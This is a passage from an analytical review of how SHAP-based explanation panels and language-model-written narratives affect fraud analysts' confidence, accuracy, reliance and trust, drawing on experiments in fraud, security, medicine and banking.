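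The researchers conclude that the choice of variant had no meaningful effect on review time. This is broadly true, but the median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform variant. Reviewers also found both confusing.

### Technical scores and human ratings

Developers often compare explanation methods with tests that need no human reviewers. A deletion test removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and measures how quickly the model's certainty falls. An insertion test adds them back in that order and measures how quickly it rises. Other tests check whether an explanation relies on only a few inputs (sparsity), stays stable when the case changes slightly, or changes when the model's decision does.

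The zero baseline did best on deletion and the filtered conditional variant did best on insertion, but reviewers found these two the least clear. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and reviewers were less confident when an explanation was sparser. The tests can still be useful, because a faithful description of a model may well be hard to read. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping them for debugging, but not as a substitute for testing explanations on people.

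The same measurements cast doubt on whether reviewers were judging the variants as defined. The researchers compared their fast neural networks with a slower, more exact calculation. The two methods agreed on the top input 90% of the time for the filtered conditional variant and the zero baseline, but only 63% of the time for the conditional variant and 53% for the search counterfactual variant. These last two variants raised reviewers' confidence the most, even though their charts often put the wrong input first. For these two, it is hard to accept the researchers' view that the differences between variants come from their definitions rather than from approximation error.

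### Where the extra confidence may come from

A Shapley panel may raise analysts' confidence because it feels like additional information. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites Budescu and Rantilla's earlier finding that people tend to be more confident in their decisions when they have ample information from several sources. The panel mostly repeats details already on the screen, but it presents them as separate reasons.

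The conditional variant can make one reason look like two. In the example above, the model used only the new address, but the panel would show red bars for both the address and the device. A reviewer could easily take the second bar as independent support for the first. This would also fit the finding that people were less confident with sparser explanations. But it can't fully account for the rise in confidence, because the uniform variant was also among the least sparse and had almost no effect on confidence.

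Participants also seem to have based their confidence partly on the score. They could see when a score was close to the middle, which meant the model was uncertain, but they couldn't see when it was wrong. When the model was more uncertain, they were much less confident (odds ratio 0.44 per unit of uncertainty), although their accuracy barely changed (0.95). When the score was further from the truth, their accuracy fell sharply (0.19 per unit of error), but their confidence fell much less (0.80). These odds ratios hold the other factors in the statistical model constant.

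### Is it automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues inferred from the gap between confidence and accuracy that explanations cause automation bias. To establish this, they would need to show that people follow wrong scores more often when they see an explanation, but they did not report how often people did so with each variant.

Over-reliance can rise or fall without changing the total number of correct decisions, so flat accuracy doesn't show whether over-reliance has changed. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases.

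| | Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanation that makes people follow more | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanation that makes people follow less | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

Over-reliance rises from 60% to 80% of the model's errors in the second row and falls to 40% in the third. Confidence could rise in either case, since people might feel surer when they agree with the model or when they have found a reason to reject it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes work by Lee and Moray, who found that people are more likely to follow automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. Extra confidence in their own decisions could therefore make people less inclined to follow the model.

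The sharp fall in accuracy when the score was wrong is the study's closest thing to evidence of over-reliance, but people can make the same mistake as a model without being influenced by it. The published figure also combines all the variants with the control, so we can't tell from it whether explanations made the problem worse.

The researchers could probably test the claim about automation bias with data they already have. Their logs record the model's prediction, the decision and the variant shown, and the researchers have released measurements from all 3,735 reviews. Some definitions of over-reliance require more than these records. von Felten and colleagues count it only when someone abandons a correct first decision after seeing wrong advice, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree. But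 because the variants were randomized, comparing how often people followed wrong scores with and without an explanation would be enough to test the claim.

Medical research provides more direct evidence of this kind. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from decision-support software made wrong clinical judgements 26% more likely. The finding does not show whether explaining the advice increases that risk.

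*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions that measured confidence and agreement separately. Its 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. These figures combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so they are an incomplete measure of over-reliance. Confidence barely changed either, so explanations don't always raise it.

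Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a warning sign of automation bias. Their stronger conclusion, that explanations encourage over-reliance, goes beyond what they measured.

### How far the results carry over to fraud analysts

Most participants knew more about machine learning than about the cases. Of the 37 participants, 28 reported moderate or high knowledge of machine learning and 25 were familiar with Shapley values. For each dataset, at most 38% said they knew the subject. Fraud analysts probably know more about their cases than about machine learning.

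The five professionals were about 12% faster than the others on a typical review. Their accuracy did not differ detectably, but the interval is again wide (odds ratio 0.94, from 0.66 to 1.34). These figures compare professionals with everyone else across all reviews, so they don't show whether explanations affected the two groups differently. If the professionals did an average number of reviews each, they contributed about 500, or about 56 in each of the nine conditions (the variants and the control). At 80% accuracy, the margin of error for each condition would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The main results also pool all five datasets, only one of which involved fraud.

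Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. In those four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. When some bias appeared among experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker than in the other studies. The survey suggests that many crowd workers had little incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Participants in the Shapley study were not typical crowd workers, but most had no professional stake in the cases either.

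The rise in confidence has better support among professionals than the claim about over-reliance, because the merchant's three analysts showed it too.

### When more confidence is worth having

Higher confidence may be useful even if accuracy stays the same. An analyst who is right 80% of the time but unsure of almost every decision will recheck and escalate cases that need neither. An explanation that raised the analyst's confidence only in the correct decisions would reduce this unnecessary work.

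*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy, uses the term "justified confidence" for well-calibrated expectations of an AI system. The idea also applies to an analyst's confidence in their own decisions. Suppose an analyst makes 80 correct decisions in every 100, with or without an explanation. Without one, the analyst is very confident in 40 decisions, and 36 of those are correct. With one, the analyst is very confident in 55. If 52 of those are correct, the extra confidence is justified. If only 44 are, high confidence no longer helps identify which decisions are correct, because 44 out of 55 is 80%, the same as the analyst's overall accuracy.

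Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not report accuracy at each level of confidence, so either could have happened in their study. Their timing data give little support to the idea that confidence saves analysts work. The median review took 0% to 5% longer with the three variants that clearly raised confidence than with no explanation, and none of these differences was significant. The mean baseline may have shortened the slowest reviews by about 12%, but the search counterfactual variant lengthened them by about 15%.

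Reviewers in this study could not escalate cases, so its results can't show whether confidence prevents needless escalations. In the merchant experiment, analysts escalated slightly more orders with the three real explanations than with the score alone, even though they were more confident with two of them. The numbers were small, but they don't support the argument that confidence prevents needless escalations.

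Whether fewer escalations save the merchant money depends on how full the review queue is. Suppose a senior analyst costs $60 an hour and always reaches the right answer, so a ten-minute review costs $10. Among orders that the merchant's analysts approved with the score alone, 9% were fraudulent. At that rate, approving an average $100 order carries an expected loss of 0.09 × $300 = $27, so on a quiet day it is cheaper to escalate the order. An explanation that made analysts confident enough to approve it themselves would cost the merchant money. When the queue is full and review time is worth 27 cents a second, the same review costs $162, and at the same fraud rate escalation saves money only on orders above about $600. Confidence that led analysts to approve smaller orders themselves would then save money, even if it did not improve their accuracy.

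## How trust builds and fails with repeated use

The merchant's analysts spent only a few hours with each kind of panel. If they shared the orders equally, each analyst reviewed about 167 with TreeSHAP in a little over two hours. At work, an analyst may use the same panel for months, and trust can grow or collapse long after the first few hours.

Nobody appears to have published a long-term study of fraud analysts who use explanations. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argues that trust develops slowly and that researchers should measure it only in long-running studies of the whole system, and by that standard fraud analysts' trust remains unmeasured. Such a study would be feasible, since *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes a trial that collected daily trust ratings from gig drivers who used an AI decision aid. For fraud review, we have to rely on short experiments, what we know about how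 analysts learn the outcomes of their cases, and some evidence from other professions.

### From first impression to habit

An analyst with a new panel hasn't yet seen any outcomes, so the first impression depends on whether the panel looks sensible. Experience affects that impression. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 students whether they would recommend a model after seeing explanations of it, which varied in whether they were faithful to the model and whether they fitted expert knowledge. The doctors trusted the model more when the explanations fitted expert knowledge, while the students trusted it more when the explanations were faithful. The groups were small, but the result suggests that professionals initially favour a panel that matches what they already believe.

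An analyst can tell within seconds whether an explanation panel fits their own reading of an order, but a dispute, which would be evidence of fraud, may take weeks to arrive. If disputes take a month, an analyst who reviews 400 orders a day for 20 working days will have formed an opinion of about 8,000 panels before learning how the first orders turned out.

An analyst can spot a false statement immediately by checking the order history, but a wrong attribution looks no different from a correct one. Trust therefore depends on the errors analysts can see, so a panel with a few obvious factual mistakes may lose more trust than one that consistently misdescribes the model.

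Eventually the analyst gets into the habit of either reading the explanation panel or skipping it. Suppose one panel points to the correct decision in 80% of cases and another in only 60%, and an analyst stops reading any panel that is wrong at least twice in the first five cases with known outcomes. The analyst would stop reading the better panel 26% of the time and keep reading the worse one 34% of the time.

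Keeping a poor panel is easier to correct than dropping a good one, because an analyst who keeps reading a poor panel sees more errors, while one who has dropped a good panel no longer sees the evidence that would change their mind. If a whole team used this rule and nobody returned to a panel they had dropped, more and more analysts would end up ignoring panels, including good ones.

Growing trust can also lead analysts to check the panel less and so miss more of its errors. An analyst who then finds fewer errors may conclude that the panel has improved.

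It's unclear how analysts rebuild trust in an AI system after they notice an error. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a paper on money-laundering detection, lists this among the field's unanswered questions.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Payment fraud analysts get slow, one-sided feedback. Deng (2026) notes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that firms often learn outcomes later, through investigations, disputes, chargebacks (reversed card payments) or law enforcement, and that a firm's decisions affect which outcomes it can observe. An analyst at a merchant like the one in the experiments would typically get the following feedback.

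| Decision | If the order was honest | If the order was fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Nothing | A dispute, often weeks later |
| Decline | Usually nothing, occasionally a complaint | Nothing |
| Escalate | The senior analyst's answer | The senior analyst's answer |

The longer an approved transaction goes undisputed, the more likely it was legitimate, because most cardholders eventually dispute fraud. If analysts hear nothing after declining an order, however, they can't tell whether it was fraudulent, no matter how long they wait. They will therefore probably find out when a reassuring green line led them to approve a fraud, but probably not when an alarming red line led them to decline an honest order. As a result, they learn to distrust green lines but rarely get to test whether red lines are false alarms.

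Relying on a misleading explanation can be expensive. Suppose the panel often shows an unusual browser version in red, although it has nothing to do with fraud, and an analyst declines all 200 orders flagged this way in a month. At the usual fraud rate of 15%, 170 of the customers are honest. If one in 20 of them complains, the analyst learns of eight or nine mistakes and may attribute them to bad luck. Given orders of $100 and the merchant's error costs, these declines lose $13,600, whereas approving all 200 orders would have lost $9,000.

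Analysts get answers fastest on the orders they escalate. An analyst who reviews 428 orders in a day and escalates 3.2% of them, the rate in the TreeSHAP arm, could get about 14 answers a day if the senior analysts report back. But analysts escalate the orders they find hardest, and a panel may do worse on these than on the rest.

Deng proposes random audits to fill such gaps. A fraud team would randomly pick some of the orders that software handles automatically and investigate whether they were fraudulent, so the sample wouldn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Audits take analysts' time immediately, but the evidence arrives later. In one of Deng's tests, which used simulated audits and assumed that nothing changed over time, software could handle 67.4% of events, but people still had to do reviews equal to 46.0% of events. The figures total more than 100% because people also audited some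 of the events that software had handled.

Deng proves that even perfect records of past cases cannot guarantee the current error rate unless someone assumes a limit on how fast it can change. The proof compares two scenarios with identical records up to now. Every automated decision still awaiting an outcome is right in one and wrong in the other, and the records cannot show which scenario is real.

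Deng therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence:

$$\text{error rate now} \le \text{average error rate in past cases} + L \times \text{average age of those cases}$$

*L* is the fastest rate at which errors could increase. Suppose a panel was wrong in 20% of past cases, which are ten weeks old on average, and its error rate can rise by at most one percentage point a week. It could then be wrong in up to 30% of cases today. Deng's full rule, which is meant to decide when software may act without a person, also allows for chance in the sample. An analyst who wants to check a panel less often because it used to be right faces the same problem, that its error rate may have risen since, but usually doesn't think about *L*.

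Retraining makes it hard to choose a small *L*. *Opening the black box*, an article from the trade body The Payments Association, says that firms often retrain fraud models daily or weekly to catch new scams. A retrained model may give an order nearly the same score as before, but for different reasons. An analyst who learned in March that the panel overstates the importance of new addresses may still discount that line in May, after retraining has made it accurate.

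### Forty-two resolved cases

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a panel is right 80% of the time or only 60%. Outcomes show which orders were fraudulent but not whether the panel described the model correctly, so here we count the panel as right if its strongest line pointed towards the true outcome (red for a fraud, green for a legitimate order).

With a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a 60% panel differs from 60%, and an 80% chance of recognizing a panel that is right 80% of the time, the analyst needs

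$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.8 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 42$$

resolved cases. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the analyst would want the panel to be right in at least 32 of the 42.

If an analyst gets back five resolved cases a week with their explanation panels attached, collecting 42 cases takes more than eight weeks. If each outcome also takes six weeks to arrive, the analyst has all 42 after about 14 weeks. By then, a merchant that retrains its model weekly has replaced it 14 times, and the 42 cases come from eight or nine versions, with about five cases from each. Pooling the cases makes sense only if those versions behave alike.

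| What the analyst wants to know | Cases needed | Weeks at five cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% or 60% of the time | 42 | 8 |
| Right 80% or 70% of the time | 153 | 31 |
| Right 80% or 60% of the time on frauds | 42 frauds | 56 |

The last row matters because a panel whose strongest line was always green would be right 85% of the time in this review band but miss every fraud. To notice this, the analyst would have to count frauds separately, and if 15% of resolved cases are frauds, five resolved cases a week would include fewer than one fraud on average.

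Analysts can learn much faster by pooling their cases. Three analysts who each get five cases a week could collect 42 in under three weeks, and a merchant's records would contain far more. This is a good reason to show analysts a panel's shared track record, as the merchant's analysts suggested, instead of expecting each analyst to work it out from memory.

### What changed during the fraud experiments

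The two main fraud experiments contain a few signs of learning, but neither ran long enough to show how it would develop. Amarasinghe and colleagues thought their analysts got better at ignoring unhelpful explanations over the experiment, but the analysts' review times don't clearly support this.

The analysts also didn't get the periodic feedback on their overall performance and mistakes that they get at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that such feedback might help analysts learn to use explanations better. They propose an experiment in which analysts practise with each panel and have a performance review, and researchers count only the decisions made after that. But if the panels add nothing, a review might instead convince analysts to stop reading them sooner, and the merchant would recover the time spent on them.

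*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the larger study of Shapley values, shows clearer signs that people reviewed cases faster with practice. Its statistical model included the logarithm of the number of cases a person had reviewed, and each one-unit increase in that logarithm cut the median review time by 21%. If the study used natural logarithms, the time fell by about 15% whenever the number of cases doubled, so the 100th review would take about 42% less time than the tenth.

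People got faster with practice, but their accuracy did not detectably change (odds ratio 0.93 per unit, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.06). Their confidence in their decisions (0.94, 0.85 to 1.04) and how clear they found the explanations (1.01, 0.88 to 1.16) also stayed about the same.

We can't tell from these figures whether people were reading the explanations more efficiently or skipping them. The estimate covers all reviews, including those without an explanation, and people may have just learned where to look on the screen. Participants averaged only about 100 reviews each, and most were not fraud analysts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* says that its controlled experiments cannot capture longer-term learning and adaptation.

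Trust does not necessarily rise with repeated use. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users' trust fell over 15 tasks. The decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the experimental conditions, so this is weak evidence of a general trend. The result also may not apply to professionals who handle hundreds of cases a day.

### Security analysts and an AI companion

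The best recent evidence on how professional reviewers adopt an AI tool over months comes from network security. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts are real intrusions and write a report to close each ticket. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI companion, a language model that looks up evidence in the centre's systems and drafts the report. Experienced colleagues could choose to use it during the last four months of the fieldwork.

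At first, the analysts used the companion on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The companion gave its lookup results as text, which a language model can invent, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The analysts had always put such screenshots in their own reports, and the language model could not produce images.

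Use rose quickly after that, and reached 47.9% of all tickets over the last four weeks. In the 105 coded tickets after the change, analysts kept some or all of the screenshots in 90% of their reports. The median similarity between the companion's draft and the final report was 96.7%, compared with 50% for the three earlier tickets. (Two independently written reports on the same incident also score about 50%, because they share names and addresses.)

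Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopted the tool because they could verify its output quickly. The timing supports this, but three tickets are too few for a good baseline. Other changes may also have contributed, since the researchers revised the report layout, analysts wrote their own instructions for the companion, and everyone had more time to get used to it. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it, probably favouring those they expected it to handle well.

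The analysts trusted the companion selectively. They used at least part of its text in 91% of the 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. Of the 40 alerts that the companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these involved the same web tunnelling service. Each alert looked odd by itself, but the analysts knew that students on this network often use such services. Similarly, a fraud analyst may accept all the facts in a panel and still reject the suspicion because they know the merchant's customers.

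The security analysts' behaviour fits the word "negotiate" in the title of *Ignore, trust, or negotiate*, a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues of clinicians and AI treatment recommendations. Researchers who record only acceptance or rejection would miss this behaviour.

We don't know whether the analysts' trust in the Companion was deserved, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The analysts stayed somewhat alert. One asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up. Another said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could reflect well-founded trust or a habit that would continue even if the tool got worse. Most of the evidence comes from three of the six analysts, and the researchers were studying their own tool among their own colleagues.

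The lesson about verification probably applies to fraud review too. When a panel shows that a device was used for disputed orders before, an analyst will trust that information sooner if one click opens those orders. The rapid adoption is less likely to carry over, because the companion did lookups and writing for the analysts. Its three main users estimated that it saved them about 30% to 50% of their time. A feature attribution replaces very little of the analyst's work and adds reading to a review that takes less than a minute.

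Police analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) also checked an AI system against evidence they knew. They look for crimes committed by the same offender, and mouse tracking showed that they often compared the system's ranking with their traditional tool, a table of offenders' behaviour. The time they spent viewing the table fell during the study, and the paper gives growing familiarity as a likely reason. But a drop in viewing time could mean either that people have become quicker at checking or that they have begun to check less, so a fraud team would have to plant some known errors to find out which it was.

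### Clinicians and child-welfare staff

Clinicians expect explanations to matter most when a tool is new. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewers showed them a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with two explanations for each alert. For one patient, only one explanation included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and for another, both included it but ranked it differently.

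The disagreements did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. Six of them said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 11 said trust grows with repeated use, consistent performance and outcomes. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first but become less important as people, especially experts, learn how useful the tool is.

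This is what clinicians forecast, and the study didn't observe whether it happened. The researchers spoke to each person once, and none of them was using an AI-driven tool at work. Eleven had experience with simpler decision aids, and three had no experience with computer-based ones. All the alerts in the scenarios were correct, so the study can't show how people react when explanations disagree and the alert might be wrong. That is the usual situation in a fraud review band, where the model is least certain.

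The forecast also assumes that people learn reasonably soon whether a tool works. An intensive care team often knows within a day whether a patient has deteriorated, although a patient who stays stable after treatment may never have been in danger. Fraud analysts face the same uncertainty about declined orders, and they also have to wait weeks to learn whether many approved orders were fraudulent. If the merchant retrains its model every week in the meantime, each update makes the tool partly new, and analysts may never reach the stage at which explanations stop mattering.

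In the child-welfare research that Chen and colleagues cite, senior caseworkers followed risk scores less closely than junior ones did. This comparison doesn't show how trust changes over a career, because it didn't follow the same people over time. The senior caseworkers may have learned from the scores' mistakes, or they may have formed their habits before the scores existed and never relied on them. A fraud team that sees the same pattern can't assume that its newer analysts will become more sceptical with practice.

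## Written explanations produced by language models

Some systems now use a language model to turn a transaction's score and its attributions into a few sentences of prose, so that analysts don't have to interpret a chart of attributions themselves. Analysts may find prose easier to read than a chart, but they may also be more likely to believe it without checking. The best evidence from financial-crime work that prose is easier to read is the opinion of three analysts at a bank. The evidence that people are more likely to believe it without checking comes from experiments, none of which involved fraud analysts.

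### From attribution to sentence

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money-mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen funds. A tree-based model scores each customer from 280 inputs. TreeSHAP then calculates how far each input moved the score, and the software keeps the ten largest contributions in either direction. A language model receives the score, these ten contributions, the value and meaning of each input, and typical values for comparison. It returns a list of red flags with reasons. Other designs also give the language model case records, such as payment histories and customer files.

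One attribution in this system is "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34". The input compares the money received in the past 7 days with the money received in the past 180. The contribution is in log-odds, so +0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4, which would raise an even chance to 58%. In the narrative, the attribution becomes "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", which is much easier to understand but no longer shows how much the input mattered.

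If a customer received $18,000 over the past 180 days, including $9,000 in the last week, a correct sentence would be "Half of the money received in the past 180 days arrived in the last week." The table shows three ways to misstate this.

| Error | Sentence in the narrative | What the bank's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "Last week's inflows were 50 times the usual level." | About 13 times, since the weekly average is $700 |
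| Invented cause | "The customer is moving money for someone else." | Nothing about why the money arrived |
| Omitted counter-evidence | "Inflows rose sharply last week." | The $9,000 was a yearly bonus from the customer's employer |

A language model can introduce wrong values and invented causes when it writes an explanation. Evidence against fraud can be lost before then, because a model that receives only ten attributions has no information about who sent the money. The instructions can also exclude such evidence. OCBC prompts its model for suspicious patterns and red flags, which leaves no clear place to mention inputs that lowered the score.

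Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate narratives from three language models on 20 alerts, without knowing which model wrote each one. The bank chose the most factually accurate model, which scored 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy but 2.9 for completeness. Across all three models, the most common mistakes were exaggerated SHAP values, sometimes ten times too large, and misread ratios between incoming and outgoing money. A tenfold error would turn a value of +0.34 into +3.4, raising an even chance to 97% instead of 58%. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

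All 20 alerts involved confirmed mule accounts, so the test doesn't show what the system writes about innocent customers. A prompt that asks only for red flags could do the most harm there, because the language model has to make a case against someone who has done nothing wrong.

One published narrative seems to contain a subtler error. It describes a customer with five accounts as an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years, and suggests that someone may be using "established accounts" for illicit purposes. The scoring model's most influential input overall is the customer's age in days, so the 32 years are probably the age of a person, not of an account. If so, the language model misread the input and based its suggestion about established accounts on that mistake. The analyst confirmed the alert as a mule account, but that doesn't show that the narrative was correct.

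### What the bank measured

The bank's first version showed analysts SHAP charts next to the score. The analysts said the charts took a long time to interpret and required familiarity with the model's inputs. After the bank added narratives, the analysts said they could form a first hypothesis about an alert sooner and with less effort. They also said the narratives drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor.

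Zhang and colleagues collected these opinions in feedback sessions. They did not report review times with and without narratives, so the gain in speed is the impression of a team of three full-time analysts, formed when the system had been running for one month.

The bank measured its yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mule accounts. Yield rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed accounts increased from about 129 to 269 a month. But the bank replaced its rules with a new scoring model at the same time, so the comparison can't show what the narratives contributed.

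The yield may not be independent of the narratives either, because the analysts read them before confirming the alerts. If persuasive prose made analysts confirm more of the doubtful cases, the yield would rise even if the system found no additional mules. The bank could test this by hiding the narrative for a random half of alerts and having someone who has not read the narratives review the outcomes.

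### Narratives and people's decisions

The largest of these experiments with people separates the effect of a narrative from that of a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants predicted either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a narrative in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

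The four groups differed significantly in their tendency to follow the AI (p = 0.03) but not in accuracy (p = 0.44). Narratives made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive narratives slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. If a narrative makes people follow such a model 10 percentage points more often, whether the model is right or wrong, they gain up to seven correct decisions in every 100 and lose up to three. The same increase would bring less benefit or none in fraud review, where analysts see the transactions the model is least certain about.

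The experiment differs from fraud review in two ways. GPT-4o made the predictions itself, so its narratives did not translate the attributions of a separate fraud model. Participants also had to wait for the full text to appear word by word before they could answer, whereas a busy analyst could skip it. The timer started only once the text was complete, so the published response times leave out much of the time people spent reading.

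### Narratives added to SHAP values

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narratives that translate SHAP values. The task was forecasting a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, and the same models had written the narratives. The researchers collected 2,730 judgements on 60 weeks of data. In the comparisons below, the readers always had the SHAP values, with or without a narrative.

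| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five earlier examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
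| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers had replaced past electricity use with values that did not fit the season, then calculated new forecasts, SHAP values and narratives. The narratives described the new attributions faithfully and made them sound sensible. The readers called 85% of the altered forecasts reliable with a narrative and 70% without one. They also called slightly more of the normal forecasts reliable when they had a narrative, so the narratives seem to have made the readers less suspicious in general.

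Something similar could happen in fraud review if a data fault set every customer's account age to zero. Analysts would then read, in a faithful narrative, that each account is very new and therefore risky. An analyst who saw "0 days" in ten panels in a row might notice the fault sooner than one who read ten well-written summaries.

The second experiment also included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise with the placebo narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and a real narrative did not significantly raise confidence in the first experiment (p = 0.62).

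The study also doesn't rule out that narratives help. For the task of predicting how the forecast changes, its interval runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about 20. More importantly, a language model can read a list of SHAP values about as easily as a paragraph. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether prose helps people who struggle with charts, which is the main argument for using it.

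### A coherent reason for the wrong verdict

Some systems let the language model investigate the case and propose a decision. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), a language model agent reviewed 60 simulated mobile payments that a classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate payments. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

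The agent was right in 39 cases. Treating every payment with a classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have been right in 43. The agent overruled the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment the classifier had labeled fraudulent and giving a coherent rationale. Six of those eight decisions were wrong.

In one case, nine different senders had paid into the receiving account and the classifier estimated a 0.677 probability of fraud. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" but cleared the payment because it was more similar to the nearest honest example than to the nearest fraudulent one. The payment was fraudulent. An analyst who checked the facts in this rationale would have found them correct, because the mistake was in how much weight the agent gave each one. Of the four kinds of check, only checking whether a fact really points to fraud could have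 exposed this mistake.

Sharma describes the coherent rationale as a source of misplaced confidence. The warning is reasonable, but no analysts took part in the study, so it could not measure their confidence. The accuracy comparison is also uncertain. If overruling the classifier were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time.

The result also depends on the unusual share of fraud in the sample. The eight payments the agent cleared against the classifier's score were 6 of the 30 frauds and 2 of the 30 honest payments. The table applies these rates to 100 payments of $100, using the online merchant's error costs, and counts only payments where the agent overrules the classifier.

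| Share of fraud | Additional frauds cleared | Additional honest payments cleared | Change in correct decisions | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3.3 | −6.7 | $2,733 |
| 15% | 3 | 5.7 | +2.7 | $447 |

At the merchant's 15% fraud rate, the agent would make more correct decisions than the classifier but still lose money, because it makes the more expensive kind of error. These figures come from only eight cases, too few to take them literally, but they show why a team should compare an agent with the plain score, on realistic cases and by cost, before considering how well the agent writes.

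Agents can also give analysts extra material to read that has little benefit. In *FAA Framework* (2025), an agent for credit card fraud took an average of seven steps per investigation, and 72% to 83% of the steps supported its final decision, so one or two steps in a typical case did not.

### Easier reading or less checking

Supporters of narratives are responding to a real problem, since few analysts could quickly make sense of an input called "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues in which narratives based on SHAP greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning compared with the raw output. The narratives did not affect how often people's decisions agreed with the model's, so better understanding need not lead to more reliance.

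Plain labels can also remove this barrier. The merchant's panels already used plain descriptions and familiar units, and a fixed reason code such as "amount is high for this card" needs no language model and can't invent a cause. OCBC's analysts compared narratives with charts labelled with technical input names. None of these studies compared narratives with a well-labelled panel, so much of the benefit they reported may come from plain wording rather than connected prose.

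Prose also takes time to read. The OCBC narrative about the customer with five accounts is about 120 words long, which takes half a minute to read at 240 words a minute. The merchant's analysts spent an average of 38 seconds on an order when they had only the score, so a text of this length would nearly double their review time. It would add proportionally much less to a money-laundering case that takes an hour and ends with a written report, and the narrative may serve as a first draft of that report.

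*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that people can rely on a written explanation instead of checking an answer themselves. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers about science articles were correct, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more wrong answers.

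The researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the study tests one-sided explanations, which may be more misleading than balanced ones. Some explanations still included objections to the answer, and the researchers kept them in. The one-sided instruction makes the study more relevant to a system like OCBC's, which is also prompted to give one side of the case.

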